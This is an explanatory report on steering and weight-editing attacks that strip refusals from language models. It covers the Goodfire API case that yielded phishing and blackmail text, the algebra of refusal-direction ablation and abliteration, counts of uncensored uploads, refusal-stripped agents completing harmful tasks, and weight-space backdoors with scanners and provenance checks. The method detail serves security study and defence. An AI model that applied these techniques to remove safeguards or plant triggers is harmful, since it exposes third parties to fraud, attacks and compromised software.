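An ordinary user of a chat website has neither the access nor the skill to steer a model. The text they type affects the activations, and Arditi and colleagues found that one string of meaningless characters reduced a small model's activations along the refusal direction. But the user has to search for text that happens to have this effect, because they can't choose a vector and subtract it from the activations.

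### A harmless-looking feature on Goodfire's service

Korznikov and colleagues used Goodfire's public API, with its default settings, to steer Llama 3.1 8B with "brand identity", one of the features that had weakened refusals most in their own tests. A company might well use such a feature to adjust its writing style, but the steered model produced harmful answers.

The paper includes five examples, two in the main text and three in an appendix. The model wrote a scam email asking for a social security number, a phishing email, a blackmail message and an essay on the benefits of a world without people over fifty. It also answered a request for instructions on cannibalism, presenting the answer as material for a story. In several answers, the model opened with a disclaimer and then did what the user had asked.

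Five examples show that this can happen, but not how often. Korznikov and colleagues give no success rate for the service and don't say how many requests they tried. No single feature had worked on most of the harmful requests in their own tests, so the examples give no reason to think that "brand identity" switched off refusals in general. Most of the answers also required little expertise. The model was a small open-weight one that anyone could download, although the paper calls it a production model.

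The case also doesn't show that an attacker could have found the feature using the service alone, because the researchers had already identified it by testing the model outside the service with an autoencoder that Goodfire had published. A customer could probably have found a similar feature by trial and error, since judging success only requires reading the replies, but this would have taken longer.

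Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and gave safety researchers access to them only on request. This would not have caught "brand identity", which is unrelated to those subjects. Goodfire also said that it filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs. If those filters were running during the test, at least five harmful answers got past them. The paper doesn't report whether the filters blocked any others.

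### Which services still operate

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its 2024 post stating that its demo interface and API "have been deprecated", meaning that it is retiring them. The notice gives no reason and does not link the decision to the findings of Korznikov and colleagues. Goodfire had already published the autoencoders for download, so anyone who can run the two Llama models can still steer them with the autoencoders' features.

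Goodfire now sells Silico, a platform whose uses include steering, and customers can upload their own models to it. Prospective customers have to request access, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* require each customer to have an order form, prohibit unlawful use and let the company suspend anyone who breaks the agreement or creates a security risk. Goodfire therefore knows who its customers are, which it could not count on with a public API.

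Neuronpedia's steering tool remains open to the public and covers chat and reasoning models, with a limit of 240 steering requests an hour. Neuronpedia's guide doesn't mention a content filter, though the site may have one. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) prohibit illegal use in general terms but add, "We're not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". The site saves steering results to make pages load faster, so its operators would have some record to examine if they suspected misuse.

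NDIF is also open to the public. Users register for a free key, and NDIF's *NNsight* describes all the hosted models as "open for public use". Registration lets the operators cut off a user, but it doesn't prevent that user from running a harmful experiment first.

### Finding a direction and applying one

Finding a good direction takes more skill than applying it. Someone has to choose well-matched sets of text and check that the resulting vector changes the intended behaviour without making the output nonsensical. These choices can make a large difference. In one of the reasoning models Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, ablating one of two versions of the refusal direction led to much higher-scoring answers than ablating the other.

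Applying a direction that someone else has found can require almost no technical knowledge. Neuronpedia's users search for a feature by description and move a slider. Goodfire's Ember had an Auto Steer mode, designed to find suitable features and strengths from a short written prompt. The company claimed that changing a feature was as easy as testing a new prompt, whereas fine-tuning required expertise, time and money. Goodfire was selling the product, so its comparison may be generous, but Auto Steer did automate part of the search for features as well as their application.

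People also share finished vectors and the text sets used to make them, as *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes, though a downloaded vector can endanger the person who uses it. Sharing lets one skilled person do the work for many others, but someone has to repeat the work for each new model. A vector with 4,096 entries won't fit a model whose activations have 8,192, and even where the sizes match, the same direction will generally represent something different in an unrelated model.

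Trial and error can replace much of the understanding of how a model works. Korznikov and colleagues built their combined directions from random ones, without working out how the model represents refusal. In Falcon 3 7B, harmful compliance rose from 5.7% with ordinary random directions to 63.4% with the combined one. In Llama 3.1 70B it reached 50.4%, about twice the rate for random directions. But in Qwen2.5 32B, the combined direction did worse than random ones. The researchers tuned the steering strength to make the attack succeed, so these rates cannot be compared with the much lower ones from their main test.

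### Restricting steering interfaces

The operator of a steering service can limit what its customers do, most simply by allowing only features on an approved list. The Goodfire case shows the weakness of choosing those features by label. Testing them is more reliable but takes much more work. Checking 1,000 features against 100 harmful requests means scoring 100,000 answers for one model at one steering strength. If customers can combine two features, checking all 499,500 pairs requires almost 50 million answers. A feature that passes might still weaken refusals on a request outside the test set.

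An operator can also refuse vectors that customers supply. This rules out ready-made refusal directions and random ones, leaving only the features on the list. A cap on strength would prevent the most extreme steering, but a cap that allowed normal use would not have stopped "brand identity", which worked at the service's default settings. Hourly limits slow trial and error but are unlikely to stop a patient attacker, because Korznikov and colleagues needed only a few hundred trials to build a combined direction.

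Identity checks make it riskier to misuse the service. They suit a platform with few business customers better than a public research site, which is largely meant to be open to anyone. A research service could offer everyone a reviewed list of features and reserve unrestricted steering for people it has checked, much as Goodfire did with the features it had removed.

The operator can also use steering defensively. Goodfire demonstrated a system that turns up a feature associated with refusal when it detects signs of a prompt attack in the activations. The company reported that this made the model much more resistant to such attacks. The demonstration did not include a customer steering the same model in the opposite direction, which would be a harder test.

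### Securing the servers

Limits on the customer interface don't stop an insider or intruder who can change the serving software directly. Some standard checks would also miss steering. A company can verify a model file by computing a short digital fingerprint from it and comparing that with the original's. Steering doesn't change the file, so the fingerprints still match. The company would also have to verify the program that runs the model and its settings, including any stored vectors.

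Ordinary security practices also protect against misuse. If a second employee has to approve every change to the serving software, one dishonest insider or one stolen password isn't enough to steer the model. A log that the person making the change can't edit would help investigators find out who added the steering and which users it affected.

A company could also send the same test questions to its live service and to a trusted copy of the model, with random word choice switched off, and compare the replies. This comparison could reveal steering that affects everyone, although small numerical differences between machines sometimes change a reply too. It would miss steering aimed at a single customer unless the test questions appeared to come from that customer.

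### Filtering text outside the model

Steering the main model doesn't alter a filter that runs as a separate program and reads the finished answer. The filter can catch a harmful answer whatever caused the model to write it, and the operator doesn't need to know in advance which features are dangerous.

Suppose steering raises harmful compliance to 42%, the highest rate Li and colleagues reported for steering alone, and a filter blocks nine in ten harmful answers. Users would then receive harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests, close to the same model's 4% rate without steering. A real filter might do worse, because an attacker can rephrase a request until an answer gets through. The filter also has to judge the whole answer, because one that relied too heavily on the opening could mistake the disclaimers in the Goodfire examples for refusals.

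Filtering incoming text by subject can also help. Someone steering a model has no need to disguise a request, and a plain request for a phishing email is easier to recognise than a disguised one. A filter that looks for the odd wording of prompt attacks may miss the plain request.

Both kinds of filter can restrain ordinary users and the customers of a steering service. They work against an insider only if permission to change the model's software doesn't also allow the insider to switch off the filter. A person running a downloaded model can leave the filter out.

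## When steering and a weight edit do the same thing

Someone running a downloaded model can ablate its refusal direction by steering, which removes the direction from the activations during every run, or by editing the weights once so that the model never produces the direction. The model behaves the same either way, so the difference between a steering attack and a weight-level attack can't lie in its replies.

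### Ablation as an edit to one matrix

Layers do much of their work by multiplying a vector by a matrix, which is a grid of weights. Suppose one component multiplies its input x by the matrix W and gets h = Wx. Ablation then removes whatever part of h lies along r̂:

h' = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh) = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)Wx

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and r̂r̂ᵀ is a matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along r̂. Grouping the factors differently doesn't change the product, so someone can multiply the matrices together before any input arrives:

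W' = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W, which gives h' = W'x

For example, suppose W = [[2, 1], [0, 1]], written row by row, with input x = (1, 1) and direction r̂ = (1, 0). With steering, the model computes Wx = (2 × 1 + 1 × 1, 0 × 1 + 1 × 1) = (3, 1), and ablation changes this to (0, 1). With the weight edit, I − r̂r̂ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0, 1]], so W' = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W = [[0, 0], [0, 1]] and W'x = (0, 1).

Steering and the weight edit both give (0, −1) for the input (2, −1). The same W' works for every input because its formula does not contain x.

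### Ablation across the whole model

Ablating a direction from a whole model takes more than editing one matrix, because many components add to the residual stream. Suppose the stream already holds (2, 1) when the component above adds (3, 1). The sum is (5, 2), and ablation leaves (0, 2). If only this component's matrix is edited, the component adds (0, 1) instead and the sum is (2, 2), because the edit doesn't remove the 2 that an earlier component added to the first entry.

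Arditi and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same effect if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream, including the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and the output matrices and biases of every attention and feed-forward block. In their proof, the stream starts with no part along r̂ and no edited component adds one, so the stream never has one. Leaving out a single component can let the direction back in, and later layers can then read it.

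The two methods match exactly in theory, but computers round their results, so the steered and edited models can differ in the last digits, which occasionally changes a word in the output. The proof also assumes that each component adds its output directly to the residual stream. Some models rescale the output first, and for them the same edit would not match steering exactly.

### Adding a vector as an edit to a bias

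Many components also add a fixed vector called a bias, b, after multiplying by the matrix, so that h = Wx + b. The bias counts among the weights, since the model learned it in training and uses the same one for every token. If someone steers by adding αv to h at every token, the result is

h' = Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

Replacing b with b + αv therefore has the same effect as steering. If b is (0, 0), v is (1, 0) and α is 2, the new bias is (2, 0). With the matrix and first input from the earlier example, both methods output (5, 1).

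Addition takes less editing than ablation. Adding a vector to the residual stream at one point requires changing only one bias, because the other components' contributions stay as they were. Many recent models have no bias terms, however, so someone would have to add one to both the model's design and its file.

Whether steering and a weight edit are equivalent also depends on where the bias sits. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares a steering vector with BitFit, a form of fine-tuning that trains only biases. A BitFit bias can sit inside a layer, before a nonlinear step that changes the gradient reaching the bias during training. As a result, a steering vector and a BitFit bias trained at the same layer are generally updated differently, even though each is a single vector.

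### One formula for steering and fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues extend the bias result to a formula that also covers fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that builds the change to a matrix from two much smaller matrices:

h' = (W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb)

ΔW and Δb are the changes to the matrix and the bias, and m₁ and m₂ set their strengths. Fine-tuning can change both the matrix and the bias, while LoRA usually changes only the matrix and a steering vector changes only the bias. The formula is exact for a single layer because it only restates the algebra.

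A steering vector is also much smaller than a weight update. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full update contains about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA update of rank 8, a typical small size, contains 65,536, and a steering vector contains 4,096.

Directional ablation doesn't fit the steering-vector form, because it changes the weight matrix by ΔW = −r̂r̂ᵀW. This is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-1 LoRA update, the smallest possible. The formula classifies changes by the term they alter, regardless of whether anyone saves them. Xu and colleagues call all these methods "dynamic weight updates", although ordinary steering leaves the stored weights unchanged.

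The rest of Xu and colleagues' account is less certain than the algebra. They tested steering, LoRA and fine-tuning at different strengths on two models with 7 and 9 billion weights, and the curves had similar shapes. To explain this, they assume that large changes push activations outside the region that later layers can handle. Curves based on this assumption fitted the data closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 is a perfect fit). But the curves have several adjustable numbers, so a good fit doesn't rule out other explanations. The experiments mainly concerned traits such as style and personality, and the researchers say they left safety-critical content largely unexplored.

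### Approximate matches in larger parts of a model

A model has nonlinear steps between its matrices, so a result for one matrix doesn't automatically hold for a larger part of the model. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes to the activations with small changes to the weights in a feed-forward part. It keeps only first-order terms, which are proportional to the size of the change. This kind of approximation gets less accurate as the change grows. For 1.01² it gives 1.02 instead of 1.0201, but for 1.5² it gives 2 instead of 2.25.

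To this level of accuracy, changing the activations that enter the feed-forward part has the same form as changing its weights, except for one term that comes from its last matrix. Steering the output of the feed-forward part can supply that term. Adila and colleagues warn that the match may not hold for large changes, which could include steering strong enough to alter a model's behaviour substantially.

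Their steering is also more flexible than adding a fixed vector, because it uses a small trained function whose output depends on the current activation. They tested it on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using questions on common sense, mathematics and long inputs. Its average accuracy was within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning, with only about 0.04% as many trained parameters.

Similar scores don't mean that the models compute the same thing, and Adila and colleagues prove that steering and fine-tuning can each do things the other can't. As a simple example, suppose a layer takes a number x and outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A weight edit can rescale F(x) but not the x that passes straight through. Steering the output with a linear function rescales both together:

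| Input x | Original output | Weight edit that triples F(x) | Steering that doubles the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Both changes turn 2 into 4 for the first input, but they disagree on the second, and no other scale would make them agree on both. Ablation at a single point in the residual stream has the same problem, because part of the stream bypasses each layer's weights.

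Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, work in the opposite direction and turn LoRA updates into steering vectors. If s is the strength of an update, the activation is approximately

h'(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s × (rate of change of h' at s = 0)

The rate of change still depends on the input x, so they average it over many inputs to get a fixed vector. Suppose an update adds (1, 0) to the activation for the input (1, 1), and (3, 0) for the input (3, 1). The average is (2, 0), which is too much for the first input and too little for the second.

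Kunda and colleagues prove upper limits on the errors from the approximation and the averaging. For the averaging, the mean squared error is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs and Q is the greatest rate at which the added vector changes with the input. In the example, L is 2 and Q is 1, so the limit is 2, while the actual error is 1. A researcher can use such a limit to see how bad the match could be, but the steered and fine-tuned models still differ.

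Cao and colleagues similarly turned the effect of fine-tuning into a steering vector by measuring activations. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences. The steered and fine-tuned models gave harmful answers at different rates, so the match was only rough.

*Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) reports a comparable gap between a fixed vector and a fuller weight change. On 12 classification tasks, it compares a learned change to the attention weights of Llama 3.2 3B with a version limited to biases. The bias-only version is an average of the desired changes, so it is a fixed steering vector. The full version's bias pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.636), but the full version also adjusted its correction to each input.

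### Where the equivalence ends

A model applies the same weights at every token, but a program can steer at some tokens and not others. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* describes Activation Addition as adding its vector at one token position. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which studies whether models can detect steering, also adds vectors at a single position. Suppose two tokens both have the activation (1, 1), and the program adds (2, 0) only to the second, giving (1, 1) and (3, 1). A changed bias would shift both tokens, and a fixed matrix would turn both into the same vector.

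It is less clear whether a weight edit can do the same thing as steering that depends on the prompt. Ordinary ablation removes more from some activations than from others, but it still multiplies them all by the same fixed matrix. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) uses a more general version of ablation to reduce social bias. It multiplies each activation's component along a chosen direction by an adjustable number λ and adds the result back to the activation. Setting λ to −1 gives ablation, and any other fixed λ is also equivalent to multiplying by a fixed matrix.

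The equivalence fails when steering depends on a condition that a matrix and a bias can't express. Suppose a program ablates a direction only when an activation's component along it is greater than 2. Components of 0, 1 and 3 then become 0, 1 and 0. A matrix and a bias acting on that component alone can only produce a straight line, which can't fit all three results. Goodfire's discounts for angry customers also depend on a condition. Someone could train a model to imitate this behaviour, but that would be fine-tuning, and the match might not be exact.

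### What still separates the threats

Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the run-time and weight-edited forms of ablation as "mathematically identical in effect" but assign them to different threat models. One changes activations while the model runs, and the other makes a persistent change to its weights. They use the two interchangeably in their experiments, which is reasonable when the aim is to measure what a model will write. For someone trying to prevent or investigate misuse, the distinction has practical consequences:

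| | Steering while the model runs | The same change saved in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Where the change is stored | In the program that runs the model, or in its settings | In the weight file |
| How long it lasts | As long as the program keeps applying it | Until someone replaces or retrains the weights, and in every copy of the edited file |
| Who must be present | Someone must control the program, though they need not watch each run | Nobody, once the edited file is in use |
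| How to reverse it | Turn off the steering | Restore the original file, or undo the edit if its details are known and it erased nothing |
| Whether a file check reveals it | No, because the weight file is unchanged | Yes, if the checker has a trusted original or its fingerprint |

An ablation saved in the weights is harder to undo than steering because it destroys information. In the toy example, the edited matrix [[0, 0], [0, 1]] could have come from [[2, 1], [0, 1]] or [[5, 7], [0, 1]], and nobody can tell which from the edited file alone. A bias edit is easier to reverse, since anyone who knows the added vector can subtract it. More training could teach an ablated model to refuse again but would not recover the original weights.

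A fingerprint check can show that a model's weights changed, but not why, because a file fine-tuned for an ordinary purpose also no longer matches the original. An inspector with both files could learn more by subtracting each edited matrix from its original. In the toy example, this leaves [[2, 1], [0, 0]], whose columns both lie along r̂. Ablation across a whole model would leave the same pattern in every edited matrix, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to do so. This follows from the algebra, but further training could blur the pattern.

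Someone with access to a server could also edit only the copy of the weights in its memory. The change would disappear when the server reloaded the model, and a check of the file on disk would miss it. Such an edit resembles steering in both respects.

Testing a model's replies can reveal that it has stopped refusing, but not whether someone steered it or edited its weights. A customer of a hosted model would see the same replies whichever method the host had used.

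Someone running a downloaded model for their own use can choose whichever form is more convenient. Arditi and colleagues say their method can edit a 70-billion-weight model for less than $5 of computing. A host can also use either form, although steering makes it easier to treat users differently. The choice matters most to someone who wants to affect strangers by publishing an ordinary weight file. Those strangers will run the file with their own software, so the harmful change has to be in the weights.

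## Altered weights and malicious uploads

Some people download a model with altered weights because they want one that never refuses. Others download one without knowing that someone has tampered with it.

### Three ways to alter a model's weights

Fine-tuning can remove safeguards added by earlier fine-tuning. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), describes several methods. In one, the attacker discards every refusal from a set of example conversations and trains the model on the rest. In another, the attacker trains the model to prefer compliant answers to refusals. Some people publish the result as a LoRA adapter, a small separate file that others load alongside the original model.

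A direct edit changes the weights by calculation, without this kind of training. The best-known version, called abliteration, removes the refusal direction from the weights, which has the same effect as ablating it at run time. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), it takes a single graphics processor. Some newer methods remove several directions. Others don't use a direction and instead search for a change that makes the model treat harmful requests more like harmless ones.

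A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. The attacker can create one by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights directly. The first harmful request reveals that a model's refusals have been removed, but a backdoored model can behave normally until the trigger appears.

### Open and concealed changes

Equally drastic changes to a model's weights can pose different threats, depending on whether the downloader knows about them. If the uploader advertises a model as lacking refusals, the downloader gets what they wanted and may use it to harm others, whereas a concealed change makes the downloader the victim.

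Steering differs from both:

| | Steering a running model | Upload advertised as lacking refusals | Upload with a concealed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who controls the running model or can steer it through a service | A downloader who misuses the model, with the uploader's help | The uploader |
| Victim | People harmed by the output, or users of a service that its host has steered | People harmed by what the downloader does | The downloader and anyone who uses the downloader's product |
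| Access needed | A way to change activations during every run | The original weights to make it, and only a download to use it | The original weights, and a way to persuade people to download the altered ones |
| Moment of attack | While the model runs | The uploader removes refusals beforehand, and the harm comes when someone misuses the model | The uploader makes the change beforehand, and it takes effect when the trigger appears |
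| Persistence | Until the steering stops | In every copy of the file | In every copy, unless later changes to the weights disrupt it |
| Spread | Limited to the steered machine or service, unless someone shares the vector | By open copying and repackaging | By copying, often by people who don't know about the change |

A model openly advertised as lacking refusals could also contain a backdoor. Someone who downloads it would expect altered weights, so they would have little reason to be suspicious of them. Other malicious uploads, such as harmful steering vectors, contain no altered weights.

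### How many models have had their refusals removed

NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. WXXI News carried the report as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

Other researchers counted more broadly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of AI in cybercrime, covers "uncensored" models made by any method. 10a Labs separated original models from compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely so the model fits on an ordinary computer. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, counted pages that advertise models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026).

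| Source | Period or date | Count on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | 2024 | About 600 abliterated models |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Up to March 2025 | 11,598 uncensored models, out of more than 700,000 examined |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 abliterated models |
| CBS News | Late September 2026 | Over 29,000 pages advertising uncensored models |

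Only the two NPR figures can reasonably be compared over time, and they show a tenfold increase. The other figures use different definitions. For example, the most downloaded model in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* is Mistral 7B v0.1, an ordinary release that its developer had never trained to refuse. The same model can also appear on several pages in different formats, so counting pages overstates the number of distinct models.

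10a Labs traced much of the recent growth to an automated tool that appeared in late 2025. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

One group of people removes refusals from models, and a mostly different group spreads the results. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original uncensored model, and 61% of them had published only one. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Other copies of the same originals can survive under other accounts and on other sites, so deleting an original rarely makes the model unavailable.

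10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, malware or similar harm. The rest could serve good or bad ends. These figures don't measure how often anyone used the projects or whether they worked.

### How easily people can remove refusals

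In 2026, the Financial Times tested an automated tool on Meta's Llama 3.3. The tool removed the model's refusals in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's article, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a poison.

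The tool's developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, since one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

Tech Against Terrorism tested the effect on a much larger set of models. It sent more than 130 models hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make, and scored each model from 0 to 100 on how consistently it refused, giving more weight to the most dangerous subjects. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 after. Every abliterated model failed the test, but the test was demanding. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave a single complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, and three in five of all the models failed.

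According to CBS News, the benchmark tests only whether a model gives the requested answer, and a complete answer could still be useless to an attacker. Tech Against Terrorism found one extremist chatbot but no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. NPR described a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" model.

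Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more knowledgeable. In a test included in Young's review of earlier research, removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study, altered coding models agreed to insert security flaws into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

### Whether newer models resist removal

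Developers could in principle train later models to keep refusing harmful requests after direct edits. Young tested whether this was happening by comparing an older and a newer release in five pairs of open-weight models, four with 22 to 32 billion weights and one smaller. He edited each model by several methods, with the same search budget and the same limit on how far the edit could change the model's first output token. He then sent each edited model 972 harmful requests that had not been used to choose the edit.

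After editing by methods that remove directions, newer models had refusal rates between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than their predecessors'. For a newer method that searches for a change without using a direction, the range was 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Newer models were therefore sometimes, but not consistently, harder to alter.

Individual results also depended on the test. In the Gemma pair, the newer model seemed more resistant to methods that remove directions, but only because of its results on requests for malicious code. On the public sets of harmful requests, the older model seemed more resistant. Young ran the newer method once on each model and measured what was left after a fixed amount of searching, so an attacker willing to search longer might remove more.

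Some researchers have trained models to resist these edits. Young cites one defence that reduced the success rate of a refusal-removing attack on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. But a defence against one attack may not stop another. Researchers tried 96 direct edits on Llama 3.1 8B models hardened against fine-tuning, and the best edits still succeeded on 79–98% of requests, compared with 99% on the undefended model.

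### Agents without refusals

An agent can do part of a harmful task itself by searching the web, sending messages or running code, whereas a model that only answers questions leaves the user to act on the answers. Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024), in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, removed refusals from an open-weight model and gave it a simple set of tools. They report that it could complete harmful tasks, such as bribing officials.

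In December 2026, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues published *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, a broader test of four families of open-weight models. They used AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks that an agent completes in several steps with simulated tools. The unaltered models refused 29–85% of the time, depending on the model, and the altered ones refused 0–3% of the time. Harmful task completion reached 73% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

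A model can agree to a task and still be too damaged to finish it, so the completion rate is more informative than the fall in refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation left the smaller GPT-OSS-20B unable to finish some of its reasoning. Siu and colleagues report that their altered models largely kept their general knowledge, tool-calling accuracy and knowledge of hazardous procedures. These results are relative to the unaltered models, some of which may have known little about a given hazard. Success with simulated tools also doesn't show that an agent could complete the same task against real people and security systems.

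Three of the four families also kept their resistance to indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. An agent could therefore obey harmful requests from its own user while still ignoring injected instructions, which would make it more dependable for the person misusing it.

Siu and colleagues call refusal steering an established "weight level jailbreak". Their conclusion concerns anyone who can download a model, and anyone who can do that can use either form of ablation. The study is therefore evidence about what an agent can do without refusals, however someone removed them.

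### Backdoors in published weights

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied altered models that people download without knowing about the change. In his threat model, someone publishes an altered model on a public site, and a developer downloads it and connects it to tools, perhaps without testing the weights for hidden behaviour. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's server, because the developer's own software runs the altered weights. The input that triggers the hidden behaviour still has to reach the model, for example in a message or a document.

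Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, tried to insert backdoors into 18 models with 124 million to 31 billion weights. In the most successful case, he changed roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%. The process took less than six minutes. When the trigger appeared, the model wrote a fixed, harmless marker word.

To see whether the change affected ordinary use, Tanveer compared the two versions' next-token probabilities with a measure called KL divergence:

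D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to token t, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical. If the original model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the altered model gave them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be about 0.02. For Phi-2, the average was 0.000015. By comparison, Tanveer fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 identically except for the random starting seed, and the average divergence between them was 0.057.

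Phi-2's most likely next token also stayed the same at every position tested. But the test used only eight prompts and covered single next tokens rather than complete answers. Of the six models, only Phi-2 stayed below Tanveer's limit for a small change. Phi-4-mini's average divergence was 4.7, and it became far worse at predicting text it had previously predicted fairly well, which might well alert someone using it.

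Insertion was unreliable. In the main set of runs, eight of the 18 models produced the exact marker. Some of the others produced it under different settings, but the largest, Gemma 4 31B, didn't come close in a run that Tanveer reconstructed from incomplete records. Most of these results come from a single attempt, so they don't give a general success rate.

Some altered models produced text formatted as a request to use a tool, which does nothing until the surrounding program carries out the request. The program can prevent damage from a backdoored model by asking the user to approve each action or by giving the model only a few harmless tools.

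### What hashes, signatures and provenance records can show

A file's fingerprint, or hash, is useful for checking a download only if the expected hash comes from a source the downloader trusts. If an attacker publishes a backdoored model and its hash on the same page, the download will match the published hash. Tanveer makes this point about SHA-256, a common type of hash.

If the attacker claims to be sharing an exact copy of a well-known model, comparing the file's hash with the original developer's will expose the change. The comparison doesn't help if the attacker presents the model as a new fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning changes the hash anyway. It also doesn't help with compressed copies, because compression rewrites the stored numbers, so even an honest copy won't match the original file.

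A digital signature can show that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the signer is honest or knew what the file contained. An attacker can sign a backdoored model with their own key, and a reputable company can sign one that an insider altered beforehand. Signatures still help exclude unknown publishers and investigate who released a file.

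Provenance records describe a model's history, including its parent model, who trained it and on what data. If someone discovers a backdoor in a model, the records can help people find related models. But an attacker can leave a step out of the record, and an honest developer may not notice that the parent model was already backdoored.

These checks matter little for models openly advertised as lacking refusals. Anyone who wants such a model already knows that its weights have been changed, and a valid signature only confirms which uploader changed them.

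### Scanning for a backdoor

A developer who has a trusted copy of the original model can look at how the weights changed. Tanveer compared corresponding rows of the weight matrices and gave each change a z-score, which measures how unusual its size is:

z = (size of the row's change − average change) / standard deviation of the changes

He flagged scores above 3. The highest score in the altered Phi-2 was 226, so the change was easy to see in the weights even though it barely affected ordinary outputs.

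A harmless change can also trigger the alarm. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama 3.2 3B and, for the two with backdoors, checked whether the model's ordinary outputs revealed the hidden text:

| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Highest z-score | Outputs containing the hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor made by direct editing | 20.4 | 0 of 39 |
| Backdoor made by fine-tuning | 14.6 | 31 of 39 |
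| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.1 | No comparable result |

The harmless version scored almost as high as the fine-tuned backdoor, so a high score alone doesn't show bad intent. Reading the outputs revealed one backdoor but not the other. A developer would learn more by checking both the score and the outputs, though three models are too few to establish how often the combination would work.

Without a trusted original to compare against, a scanner has to search for the trigger. Tanveer's scanner tries unusual tokens in different contexts and looks for suspicious replies, such as requests to run a program. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". Tanveer ran it on five backdoored models and 17 clean ones. It labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a company that accepted only models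 labelled "clean" would have rejected all 22.

Blocking only models labelled "backdoored" would have worked better, stopping four of the five without a false alarm. But 17 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even a rule that wrongly blocked 16% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 17, assuming the tests are independent (0.84^17 ≈ 0.05). Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules on these same models, so it could do worse on new ones.

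Compression might disable some backdoors by accident. Three of the models in Tanveer's rounding tests reliably produced the hidden text at first, but none did so after he rounded their weights to a very coarse scale. He warns that he only simulated compression, and that an attacker could design a backdoor to survive it. Other researchers have tried to disable backdoors with steering.

### The policy dispute over open weights

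In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published an open letter defending open-weight models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. The signatories urged policymakers not to impose broad "premature restrictions", while the US government was proposing curbs on some Chinese models. OpenAI and Google signed later, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* (2026).

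Supporters say that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. The letter also says that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders. Hugging Face's experience that month supports the last point. While its staff were investigating an attack on its servers, a commercial model's safeguards blocked their requests, so they turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Neither The Indian Express nor CBS News reports that anyone had removed GLM's refusals, so the case is clearer evidence for open weights in general than for models without refusals.

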